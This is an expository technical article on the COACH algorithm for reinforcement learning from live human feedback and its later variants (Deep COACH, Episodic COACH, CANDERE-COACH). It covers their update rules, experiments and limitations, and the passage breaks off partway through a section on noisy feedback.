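# Deep COACH and the later use of James MacGlashan's COACH idea in learning from human feedback

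## What COACH claims about human feedback and how it learns from it

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an algorithm for teaching an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, through live feedback from a person. A trainer watches the agent act and signals approval or disapproval, and the algorithm immediately adjusts the agent's behavior. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm along with the claim that whether a trainer praises or criticizes an action depends partly on how the agent has been behaving up to then. A researcher can accept this claim and train agents by another method, or run the algorithm on a different kind of feedback, so a later project may keep only one of the two.

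James MacGlashan is a reinforcement-learning researcher and, as of 2025, a senior staff research scientist at Sony AI. He wrote the COACH paper with Mark Ho, Guan Wang and Michael Littman of Brown University, Robert Loftin and David Roberts of North Carolina State University, and Bei Peng and Matthew Taylor of Washington State University. An unrelated method, also called COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans), has a person tell the agent which way to correct an action. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019) work with a deep-learning version of that method in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*.

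### Policies, values and advantages

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states. In each state it takes an action, receives a numerical reward and lands in a new state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. V(s), the value of state s, is the total future reward the agent can expect from s if it keeps to its policy, with distant rewards usually counting for less than near ones. Q(s,a) is the total it can expect if it takes action a now and goes back to its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

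A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how often the agent picks each action. A positive advantage therefore means an action is better than the agent's average in that state. If the agent always takes the same action in some state, the advantage of that action is zero, however good or bad the action is.

Policy gradient methods improve a policy by making small changes in the direction that raises expected reward. They make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Many of these methods are "actor-critic" algorithms, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned component that estimates V and uses that estimate to evaluate each step. MacGlashan and colleagues replaced the critic with a person.

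### Earlier ways of reading feedback

An agent can easily learn the wrong behavior if it treats a trainer's signals as the reward, which is the obvious way to use them. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, describes a trainer who wants a robot to reach a flag and gives it a large positive signal for moving closer and a small negative one for moving away. The robot gains more reward than it loses each time it moves back and forth, so it has no incentive to reach the flag.

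TAMER, developed by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, avoids these loops. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest prediction, ignoring any feedback that might come later. When the agent makes decisions quickly, TAMER divides each feedback signal among the recent decisions. Stone counts TAMER and COACH among the earliest work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that later helped to produce ChatGPT. He describes both as using human preferences as a reward signal, which fits COACH rather poorly, since its inventors started from the view that feedback is a comment on behavior and should not be maximized like a reward.

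TAMER fits a target, and it works best if the target doesn't change. MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback "policy-independent" if it depends only on the quality of the action, and "policy-dependent" if it also changes with the agent's current policy. Wang gives the example of a school grade, where a B delights a student who usually gets Cs but disappoints one who usually gets As. Researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but this didn't establish that feedback is policy-dependent, because trainers also get tired, which could also explain the decline.

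### The virtual dog

To separate the two explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without touching the green ones. After every step, the participant gave feedback by moving a slider, which the researchers coded from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats), with "Do Nothing" at zero.

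Wang describes a grid with two rows of five cells. The dog started one cell in from the bottom left corner, and the goal was in the bottom right corner. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. An "alright" dog also avoided them but wasted two moves by first stepping left, away from the goal, before going up and around.

The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had, showed them examples, and then ran three episodes in which the dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. In the first two episodes, the dog's behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. In the third, it was alright for everyone. The researchers measured the feedback on the first step of the third episode, which was the same step to the left for all participants.

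| Condition | Dog's earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

There is strong evidence that feedback in the improving condition differed from feedback in each of the other conditions (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). The steady and degrading conditions did not differ reliably from each other. The evidence that people praised the improving dog is weaker. It comes from a one-sided test with Z = 1.71, and the mean is so far below the median that some participants must have punished the step.

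MacGlashan and colleagues then proposed the advantage as a good model of human feedback. Their dog data only partly support this, although that is an inference from the published numbers and not a conclusion they draw. In the steady condition, participants had seen the dog take the same first step every time, and an action that an agent always takes has an advantage of zero. Yet the feedback was clearly negative, and its mean was further from zero than in either of the other conditions. If feedback tracked the advantage, the degrading dog should also have received lower feedback than the steady one, because its step was worse than its usual behavior. Its mean was higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

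Even the praise for the improving dog matches the advantage function only with an extra assumption. Q is defined on the assumption that the agent returns to its usual policy after the step. A dog that steps left and then resumes its old habit has wasted two moves and still walks through the green cells, so by this definition the step's advantage is negative. People who praised the step presumably took it as a sign that the dog had changed its policy.

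Wang suggests that a trainer who sees no improvement for a long time may become disappointed and give zero or even negative feedback, which would explain the result in the steady condition. Participants may also have compared the step with the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach. The experiment shows that the sign of feedback can depend on the policy. The claim that feedback equals the advantage is a further hypothesis, and Wang, a co-author of the COACH paper, concedes that the advantage cannot represent human feedback perfectly.

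### What good trainers do

The other argument for the advantage comes from behavior analysis, the field that studies how reward and punishment shape behavior. Its textbooks teach trainers to give less praise for a good action as the learner adopts it (diminishing returns), and to match the strength of feedback to the size of the improvement or decline (differential feedback). They also teach what MacGlashan and colleagues call policy shaping, in which the trainer praises a mediocre action while it improves on what the learner was doing, then criticizes it once the learner can do better.

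Feedback equal to the advantage has all of these properties. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues show this with three actions in a single state. They assume that the agent already behaves optimally everywhere else and that each action takes it to some other state, so the Q values stay fixed while the policy in this one state changes. If the Q values are 0, 5 and 10, an agent that picks the worst action 98% of the time and the others 1% each has V = 0.15, while one that picks the best action 98% of the time and the others 1% each has V = 9.85.

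| Action | Q | Advantage for the agent that favors the worst action | Advantage for the agent that favors the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.15 | −9.85 |
| Middle | 5 | +4.85 | −4.85 |
| Best | 10 | +9.85 | +0.15 |

Feedback for the middle action goes from +4.85 to −4.85 although the action itself has not changed, which is policy shaping. Praise for the best action shrinks from 9.85 to almost nothing as the agent adopts it. This is convenient for a trainer because an agent that has learned its task needs hardly any feedback, and the trainer doesn't have to switch it from a training phase to a working phase.

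### The update rule

After each action, COACH changes the parameters of the policy, written θ, as follows:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here f is the trainer's feedback, α is the learning rate, which scales the step, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. Positive feedback moves them in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite one. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for common actions receiving feedback more often than rare ones.

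Suppose the policy stores one preference number per action and converts these to probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher preferences higher probabilities. The learning rate α is 0.05, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations. If the agent stuck on the worst action tries the middle one and gets +4.85, its preference for the middle action rises by about 0.24, its preference for the worst falls by about the same amount, and its preference for the best barely changes.

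The rule converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies one condition on average:

E[f] = Q(s,a) − v(s)

The term v(s) can be any quantity that is the same for every action in the state. It drops out because the probabilities of all the actions must sum to one, so a bonus or penalty applied equally to all of them raises some probabilities and lowers others by amounts that cancel. Choosing v = V gives the advantage, and v = 0 gives plain Q.

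This latitude makes the result from the steady dogs less of a problem. Trainers who are too harsh still meet the condition if they are equally harsh about every action available in that state. But the differences in their feedback between actions must be proportional to the differences in Q. Q depends on the agent's policy, and a trainer can only estimate that policy by watching the agent. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later analyzed convergence under several kinds of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021).

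### Late and sparse feedback

A robot that decides thirty times a second has moved on by the time a person reacts. The lag is typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and people comment on only a fraction of what they see. The practical version, Real-time COACH, therefore applies each signal to the decision made d steps earlier, and it keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent decisions. At every time step it carries out two updates:

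e ← λe + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a), for the state and action d steps ago

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the record fades. At 0, feedback applies to a single decision, and at values close to 1 it also applies to decisions made much earlier. Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different fading rates, and the trainer chooses among them, for example by pressing a different button. One practical reason for this, Wang reports, is that some trainers in a pilot study gave feedback so often that it could make learning unstable when combined with a long trace. A short trace suits frequent comments on single actions, while a long one suits feedback on a whole stretch of behavior.

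### Three algorithms in simulation

The published conference paper includes a test with artificial trainers. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth +5, and the direct route ran through cells worth −1 each. MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with a simplified TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q from rewards and picks the action with the highest estimate. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times and cut off any episode after 1,000 steps.

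| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Policy-independent, with +1 for each correct action | Failed, by looping to prolong the episode | Slightly the best | Good |
| The advantage under the current policy | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very bad at first; 29% of runs timed out in all 100 episodes | Best |

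COACH was the only one of the three that worked with every kind of feedback, though it needed a trace for the sparse task rewards. Its win in the last row was expected because the program there computed the exact quantity that the algorithm's guarantee covers. Real trainers do not comment on every step. In Wang's further simulations with advantage feedback, TAMER stopped converging when feedback covered less than 60% of steps, while COACH performed about equally well at any density from 30% up.

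### The TurtleBot

The last test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. A co-author of the paper trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, whose buttons gave −1, +1 or +4. The delay d was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Signals of −1 and +1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, which loses half its strength in under half a second. The +4 signal used a trace with λ = 0.9999, which keeps about 70% of its strength after two minutes, so one press could credit nearly everything the robot had done in a session.

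The robot learned five behaviors involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check the result. The three simple ones were following the ball, hiding from it, and "push–pull", which meant approaching the ball when it was far and backing off when it was near. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When the trainer then set out both, the robot went back and forth between them. The fifth used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and pressed +4 when it arrived. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder even when the ball wasn't visible.

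TAMER, with the same visual features, learned the three simple behaviors but not the two composite ones. It could not credit a long history, so the lure did not work, and it tended to forget old behaviors while learning new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting on purpose. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

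The cause is that TAMER treats each signal as a sample of the "true" feedback for an action. The burst of rewards had set a high estimate for staying. A single small reward, being lower than the estimate, dragged it down until driving forward looked better. Under COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action it follows, and silence changes nothing. (The simplified TAMER in the grid simulations could not have unlearned in this way, because by its printed rule it simply added each signal to a running total.)

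The robot study is a demonstration by someone who knew the theory and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, so it gives little evidence of what an untrained person could achieve. It also used a variant of the update rule that changes the action preferences directly. The researchers built the visual features by hand around the colors of the two objects. That dependence matters for any richer task and is one reason to want a version that trains a neural network, such as the Deep COACH that Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

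## How Deep COACH trains a neural network from live feedback

The TurtleBot's policy was linear, meaning it scored each action with a weighted sum of image features that MacGlashan and colleagues had built by hand. A linear policy can't reliably recognize an object from raw pixels, because the object can appear anywhere in the image and at any size. A neural network can learn to do so, but it usually needs far more data than one person can supply by pressing buttons.

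Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH to get by with little feedback. Their agent moves through a room in the video game Minecraft. At each step it receives a color image of 84 by 84 pixels, or about 21,000 numbers, and either goes forward, turns left or turns right. (*Deep COACH* is also a name for the unrelated method in which a person corrects the agent's actions, as in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018).)

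### The frozen encoder

Before a person gives any feedback, the agent moves around at random and collects 10,000 images. The researchers use these to train an autoencoder, which combines an encoder network that compresses each image to 100 numbers with a decoder network that approximately reconstructs the image from them. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the 100 numbers end up holding most of what is visible in the image.

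The researchers then drop the decoder and freeze the encoder. Feedback trains only two small layers, with no more than 30 hidden units, that turn the 100 numbers into a probability for each action, so there are only a few thousand parameters to learn. Freezing the encoder also reduces the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones, and the same encoder can be used for other tasks in the same environment. Collecting the random images takes none of the trainer's time, but the published training times don't include this step.

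### From a button press to an update

The agent always takes the action with the highest probability. If it sampled actions according to their probabilities, its behavior would be erratic and hard for the trainer to judge. The theory behind the update assumes sampled actions, but Arumugam and colleagues accept the mismatch to make the trainer's task easier. They describe the greedy choice as consistent with the original COACH, although the published pseudocode for Real-time COACH samples actions from the policy.

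The trainer gives +1 or −1, and the algorithm records silence as 0. Deep COACH has no equivalent of the TurtleBot's +4 button and doesn't add up rapid presses, so a trainer can't use a single signal to mark one improvement as larger than another. The algorithm pairs each signal with the previous step to allow for reaction time. Arumugam and colleagues put this delay at just over a second. A footnote in their paper gives a rate of four actions per second, which seems inconsistent with sessions of 10 to 15 minutes that contained only hundreds of steps.

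When a signal arrives, the algorithm stores it with the steps that led up to it. This "window" reaches back to the previous signal, up to a limit of ten steps. For each step, it contains the state, the action and the probability p that the policy gave that action at the time. The algorithm keeps these windows in a replay buffer, a memory from which it can draw the same experience many times.

At every step, the algorithm draws 16 windows at random. For each one it builds an eligibility trace e by starting from zero and going through the window in order:

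e ← λe + [π(a|s) / p] · ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the action's probability under the current policy, and ∇log π is another way to write the ∇π/π of the original COACH rule. The algorithm then updates the parameters θ of the two trainable layers:

θ ← θ + α · [ (1/16) · Σ F·e + β · ∇H ]

F is the feedback at the end of a window, and the sum runs over the 16 windows. H is the entropy of the policy in the agent's current state, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. In the experiments, λ was 0.35, the learning rate α was 0.00025 and β was 1.5.

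With λ at 0.35, the second-to-last step gets 35% as much credit as the last, and the third-to-last gets 12% as much. Ignoring the ratio π/p, the last three steps of a full window receive about 96% of the credit, so the ten-step limit has little effect.

Replay lets Deep COACH use each feedback signal many times. In a session of 500 steps it draws about 8,000 windows, so if the trainer gives 100 signals, it uses each one about 80 times on average. The policy therefore no longer stays unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback, because Deep COACH keeps updating it from stored feedback at every step.

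The ratio π(a|s)/p is an importance weight that corrects for the stored steps coming from earlier versions of the policy, which may have given actions different probabilities. If an action is now half as likely as it was when the agent took it, the algorithm gives that step half the weight. The correction is only approximate because a greedy agent always takes the most probable action, rather than taking it with probability p.

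The entropy term pushes the action probabilities toward equality, which suits the greedy choice. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the agent takes the first action every time, so its behavior looks decisive. Yet a small update is enough to put another action on top, so the trainer quickly sees criticism take effect. The entropy term also limits the damage from mistaken feedback by keeping the policy from fitting past feedback too closely. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, add the usual reason for an entropy bonus, that it encourages exploration. This matters less here because the agent doesn't pick its actions at random.

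### Two tasks in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with linear COACH and Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER. Like Deep COACH, Deep TAMER has a frozen encoder and a replay buffer, but its network predicts feedback instead of setting action probabilities. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people each spend 15 minutes training it to play the Atari game Bowling. Its average score passed the trainers' own after seven minutes, while the original linear TAMER failed to learn the game.

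In the Minecraft comparison, all three algorithms used the same pre-trained encoder design, and Deep TAMER's trainable layers were the same size as Deep COACH's. The room was a 10-by-10 grid with a gold block in the center. In the goal-navigation task, the agent started from a random place and had 200 steps to reach the block. The researchers scored each episode as 200 points for reaching the block minus one point per step, but the agent never received this score.

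In the perimeter-patrol task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Arumugam and colleagues chose this task partly because it is hard to express as a reward. An agent that earned points at each corner, for example, would learn to stay in one corner and collect them. They therefore tracked the agent's distance from the center and its angle around the center over 500 steps. In a good patrol, the distance stays steady while the angle changes at a regular rate.

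| Algorithm | Goal navigation (five trials) | Perimeter patrol (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Reached the block consistently after a few episodes | Circled the room regularly, with brief lapses |
| Deep TAMER | Also reached it consistently, but needed a lot of feedback before its behavior changed | Moved around the edge slowly, with frequent stops |
| Linear COACH | Completed some episodes but did not generalize | Showed little regularity |

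Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, so the clearest difference in their final performance comes from just three patrol runs.

All three algorithms had characteristic failures. Late in the patrol task, the Deep COACH agent sometimes cut into the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to a few updates from the replay buffer, and the agent almost always recovered after a few more. In some Deep TAMER trials, forgetting became irreversible. Deep TAMER agents also got stuck alternating between left and right turns. The algorithm credited each feedback signal to everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 2 seconds earlier, so successive signals covered overlapping periods and affected opposite turns.

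Linear COACH could get stuck on a single action that no amount of feedback would change. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that this came from mapping a large input directly to a few outputs. Another possible explanation is the softmax. Under the standard COACH rule, feedback changes the preference for the chosen action in proportion to 1 − π(a|s), so an agent that is almost certain of an action is almost impossible to correct. Criticism moves the preference for an action with a probability of 0.999 only 1/600 as far as it would at a probability of 0.4. Deep COACH's entropy bonus keeps the policy from becoming that certain, and the TurtleBot study used a variant of the rule that changes preferences directly.

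If this explanation is right, an entropy bonus might have improved linear COACH even without a neural network. The experiments can't show whether it would have, because Deep COACH differs from the linear version in several ways, including the extra layer, the replay buffer, the entropy bonus and the optimizer. Arumugam and colleagues call their modifications critical, but they report no runs that add or remove them one at a time.

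### How far the results go

Both trainers had co-written the paper. They left several hours between trials and did a warm-up run before each one to reduce bias, but they knew how the algorithms worked and had an interest in the result. They also chose the settings by what they call "prolonged but informal tuning", and it is unclear how much tuning each algorithm received. Poole and Lee add that the small number of test environments makes it hard to know how much Deep COACH improves on earlier methods in general, and that nobody compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

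Arumugam and colleagues criticize the Deep TAMER paper for not reporting how much feedback its trainers gave, but the paper, by Warnell and colleagues, does report around 1,000 signals per session. That is over ten times as many as Deep COACH needed in Minecraft, but the two tasks are too different for the totals to show which algorithm learns more from each signal. Deep TAMER's Bowling agent made about 20 decisions per second, while the Minecraft agent made only a few hundred in a whole session.

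Arumugam and colleagues left a study with non-expert trainers to future work, and no thorough one seems to have followed. The closest is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback* (Sow and Taylor, 2021), an apparently unpublished manuscript. Sow and Taylor reran Deep COACH as a baseline for their own algorithm. In the goal-navigation task, a program replaced the human trainer and gave feedback based on whether each step brought the agent closer to the block. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block. The feedback did not depend on the agent's policy, so the result suggests that Deep COACH can learn a simple task from such feedback.

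Sow and Taylor also had ten people train agents to play Bowling, where Deep TAMER did better than Deep COACH over 15 minutes. They attribute this to sparse and delayed rewards. The settings, which they carried over from Minecraft, may also have contributed. Warnell and colleagues had found that people usually judged a throw two to four seconds later, often after seeing how many pins fell. At 20 decisions per second, a ten-step window covers only half a second, so the feedback would not be applied to the throw. If Sow and Taylor ran the game at a similar speed, their result reflects a poor choice of window more than a weakness of the COACH idea.

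Larger studies with ordinary people have used TAMER and its descendants. In Li, Hung and Whiteson's *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, most of them children, trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario. *CREW* (2024) describes an experiment in which 50 recruited people each trained an agent on three tasks with a version of Deep TAMER. Neither study shows how ordinary people would fare with Deep COACH.

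The Minecraft experiments also add little evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy. In both tasks, the trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues interpret as policy dependence. But most of the feedback in the goal-navigation task was criticism of early mistakes. A trainer who criticizes every mistake, whatever the agent's policy, will also give less feedback as mistakes become rarer. Fatigue could also have reduced feedback, though it doesn't explain why feedback rose again late in the patrol task, when the trainers had lapses to correct.

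The decline in praise is better evidence, because a policy-independent trainer who praised every correct action would praise the agent more often as it improved. But these trainers knew the theory and may have deliberately stopped praising behavior the agent had already learned.

### When stored feedback goes out of date

Deep COACH keeps the core of COACH's update rule and the claim that feedback depends on the current policy. But if that claim is true, feedback can go out of date, and training with a replay buffer will continue to use it. Arumugam and colleagues discuss the mismatch between old and new policies only as a difference in how often the agent takes each action. The following example is derived from their algorithm but does not appear in their paper.

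In this example, the agent faces only one decision, a choice among the three earlier actions with Q values of 0, 5 and 10. The trainer gives +1 if the chosen action's advantage is positive and −1 if it is negative.

| Action | Q | Probability at first | Advantage at first | Probability later | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.35 | −4.5 | 0.1 | −7.5 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.40 | +0.5 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
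| Best | 10 | 0.25 | +5.5 | 0.6 | +2.5 |

At first, the agent takes the middle action because it has the highest probability. The policy's average value is 4.5, so the action is slightly better than average, and the trainer gives +1. The policy then improves until its average value is 7.5. The trainer would now criticize the middle action because it is worse than average, but the buffer still contains the old +1.

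When the algorithm draws that window, the importance weight is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the update has three quarters of its normal strength but still pushes toward the middle action. With a softmax over three preferences, it raises the preference for the middle action by 0.525α and lowers the preference for the best one by 0.45α, so the stale praise mostly takes probability away from the action the trainer wants.

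No importance weight can fix this. The weight is a ratio of two probabilities, so it is never negative and can't turn praise into criticism. It corrects for how often the agent takes an action, not for how the trainer judges it. The entropy bonus may even hide the problem. When all the probabilities stay close to one third, the weights stay close to 1, but a small change in the probabilities can still change which action the greedy agent takes and therefore what the trainer sees.

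Ordinary actor-critic methods can avoid this because they store the reward and recalculate the advantage with an up-to-date critic. In Deep COACH the critic is a person, who gives feedback once and can't revise it each time the algorithm samples the window. Reusing old feedback is consistent with Deep TAMER's assumptions, since it treats feedback as independent of the policy. But if people's feedback does depend on the policy, Deep TAMER's stored data will be inconsistent too.

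*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a related problem in D-COACH, the method based on corrections. Each correction is relative to what the robot did at the time, so old feedback can be misleading. D-COACH therefore keeps only a small buffer of recent feedback. A later version, BD-COACH, trains a model to predict what correction a person would give for a given action in a given state. A similar model for COACH would also have to account for the agent's policy.

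Even with ordinary rewards, a larger buffer holds more data from outdated policies. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) derives a "staleness penalty" that grows with the size of the buffer for this reason. *Policy as Data* (2026) presents a method that deliberately reuses old advantage estimates, and similarly finds that a longer buffer averages over more estimates but can bias learning toward older policies. Arumugam and colleagues set no limit on their buffer, so the first signal of a session could still affect the last update.

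How much this hurt Deep COACH in Minecraft is unknown. The lapses in the patrol task fit the explanation, since they came from replayed feedback, but ordinary catastrophic forgetting would look the same. The sessions were short, and criticism of a clear mistake, such as turning away from the gold block, stays correct even as the agent improves. The risk is greater when a trainer praises a mediocre action as a step toward a better one, which is the kind of teaching COACH was meant to allow.

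## Later versions of COACH: convergence and wrong feedback

COACH's convergence guarantee depends on feedback that behaves like the advantage. A real trainer may follow another feedback scheme or press the wrong button. Episodic COACH, by Shah and colleagues, changes the update rule so that it works with several schemes. CANDERE-COACH keeps the original rule and adds a filter for mistaken feedback.

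### Three kinds of feedback

Shah and colleagues, who include Michael Littman from the original COACH team, assume that an agent can't know in advance which scheme its trainer will choose. They analyze three:

| Feedback | Signal after action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Reward | R(s,a), the immediate reward for that one step |
| Policy | 1 if a is what the trainer's target policy would do, otherwise 0 |
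| Advantage | A(s,a) under the agent's current policy |

Only advantage feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves. Reward feedback doesn't account for the future, so the algorithm has to learn which steps lead to better results later. Shah and colleagues concede that people rarely give feedback this way.

Episodic COACH carries out two updates at every step:

e ← e + ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

θ ← θ + α · γ^t · f · e

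Here t is the number of steps since the episode began, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k. The trace e starts at zero in each episode and does not decay, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the original algorithm. The factor γ^t, which is not in the original, gives later signals less weight.

An action at step t stays in the trace at full strength, so every later signal in the episode also applies to it. Its total credit is

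γ^t · (f now + γ · f one step later + γ² · f two steps later + …)

If f is the reward, the part in brackets is the discounted total from that step on, and its average is Q(s,a). So Episodic COACH makes the same average update as REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm, and has the same guarantee of reaching a local optimum or a saddle point (a flat spot that isn't an optimum). The derivation treats the policy as fixed during an episode, but the algorithm changes it after every signal. This should matter little if the learning rate is small.

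### The missing discount

Shah and colleagues use a five-state example to show how the original COACH can go wrong. The agent starts in the middle and can go left or right. If future rewards count in full, left is worth about 14 and right about 10. If only the next reward counts, left is worth about 4 and right is still worth about 10. These numbers fit a left path that gives rewards of 4 and then 10, so its value is 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if the discount factor γ is above 0.6.

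With a discount factor of 0.5, going left is worth 9 and the agent should go right. But COACH's update has no discount factor. With a trace that doesn't fade, it credits the left path with the full 14 and learns to go left.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because COACH can also use a trace that fades. Sow and Taylor show that if COACH updates only at the end of each episode, λ acts as the discount factor. By that reasoning, if a trainer set λ to 0.5, the left path would be worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, and the agent would go right.

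Shah and colleagues accept that λ can discount future rewards, but point out that γ^t also reduces the weight of states the agent reaches late in an episode, as the standard objective requires. COACH gives an update at step 10 as much weight as one at the start. The difference should matter mainly when the policy can't be adjusted separately in each state, such as when all states share one network's parameters.

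The extra factor would be a problem for the TurtleBot, which makes thirty decisions a second. With γ = 0.99, a signal given ten seconds into an episode would have about 5% of the strength of one given at the start, and a signal given after a minute would have practically no effect, so the trainer would have to keep starting new episodes.

### Matching a target policy

For policy feedback, Shah and colleagues treat the 1s and 0s as rewards. An agent that always matches the target receives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mismatch removes a term, so the target policy has the highest total. They also show that a policy close to the target loses only a little of the true reward. These results do not fully prove that the algorithm finds the target, because they assume that Episodic COACH gets close to the best policy, while the earlier result in the same work guarantees only a local optimum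 or saddle point.

The sum also has to go on forever. If reaching a goal ends the episode, the feedback ends too, and the agent can gain by delaying. With γ = 0.9, three correct steps to the goal give a total of 2.71, while alternating correct and incorrect moves forever gives 5.26. Q-learning had this problem in the original COACH simulations. Episodic COACH has the same incentive because it also maximizes the discounted total.

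Shah and colleagues state that the original COACH converges to a poor policy under this feedback "for the same reason" as under reward feedback, but they give no separate example. That reason doesn't easily apply here. By their argument, the target policy is best at every discount factor, so ignoring the discount shouldn't change the result. With λ = 0, the original rule just makes each matching action more likely.

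### Why later advantages cancel

A trace that never fades seems risky under advantage feedback. The advantage already includes an action's long-term consequences, so adding all the later signals might count them twice. It doesn't, because the advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's own probabilities. For the earlier agent that favored the worst of three actions, the average is:

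0.98 × (−0.15) + 0.01 × 4.85 + 0.01 × 9.85 = 0

Each later signal therefore has an expected value of zero whatever the agent does now, so the action's expected credit equals its own advantage. The trace makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them.

The cancellation can easily fail, though Shah and colleagues don't discuss this. COACH still works if a trainer is equally harsh about every action in a state, but with a trace, an action is penalized for leading to states where the trainer is harsher. Buttons that give only +1 or −1 cause a similar problem. If the trainer reported only the sign of the advantage, the agent described above would receive average feedback of −0.96 instead of zero.

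Shah and colleagues contradict themselves about how the original COACH handles advantage feedback. They write in their abstract and conclusion that it can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but in the body they accept the original argument that it should converge when feedback equals the advantage. Their criticism therefore concerns kinds of feedback that COACH wasn't designed for.

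### The grid test

Shah and colleagues also ran a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a program gave the feedback. They ran each algorithm ten times with each kind of feedback. Each run had 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Episodic COACH | Q-learning | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Succeeded | Succeeded | Did poorly |
| Policy | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Advantage | Succeeded | Succeeded | Had difficulty |

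Under reward feedback, TAMER chases the next reward and never plans ahead.

No one has proved why Q-learning succeeded with advantage feedback. The algorithm is designed for a fixed reward, but the advantage changes whenever the policy does, so the two have to converge together. Shah and colleagues conjecture that carefully lowering the learning rate over time could ensure this. The success may also depend on the task, since Q-learning mostly did poorly with advantage feedback in the grid that MacGlashan and colleagues used. The new test did not include the original COACH, so it can't show whether the changes improve learning in practice.

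Sow and Taylor's own algorithm, VR-COACH, goes further and treats all feedback as reward. It restores the critic that COACH had removed, and the critic learns to predict the trainer's future feedback. If people really gave the advantage as feedback, the expected total of future feedback would be zero in every state, and the critic would have nothing useful to predict. In Sow and Taylor's experiments, VR-COACH learned the simple control task Mountain Car faster than COACH and TAMER.

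### Filtering out mistakes

All of these proofs concern feedback that is right on average. In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) studied what happens to Deep COACH when many of the feedback signals are wrong. They used three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), fetching a key to open a door and reach a goal (Door Key), and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander).

Their teacher was a program with an expert policy. It gave +1 if the agent chose the expert's action and −1 otherwise, and the researchers reversed a fixed share of the signals at random. Reversing a share p multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2p. At 40%, the average signal keeps its sign but has only a fifth of its original strength. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH learned Cart Pole at that noise level, though slowly. With a budget of 1,000 signals, it did much worse and lost what it had learned.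 Replay probably contributes, because the algorithm keeps drawing the same wrong labels from a store too small for them to average out.

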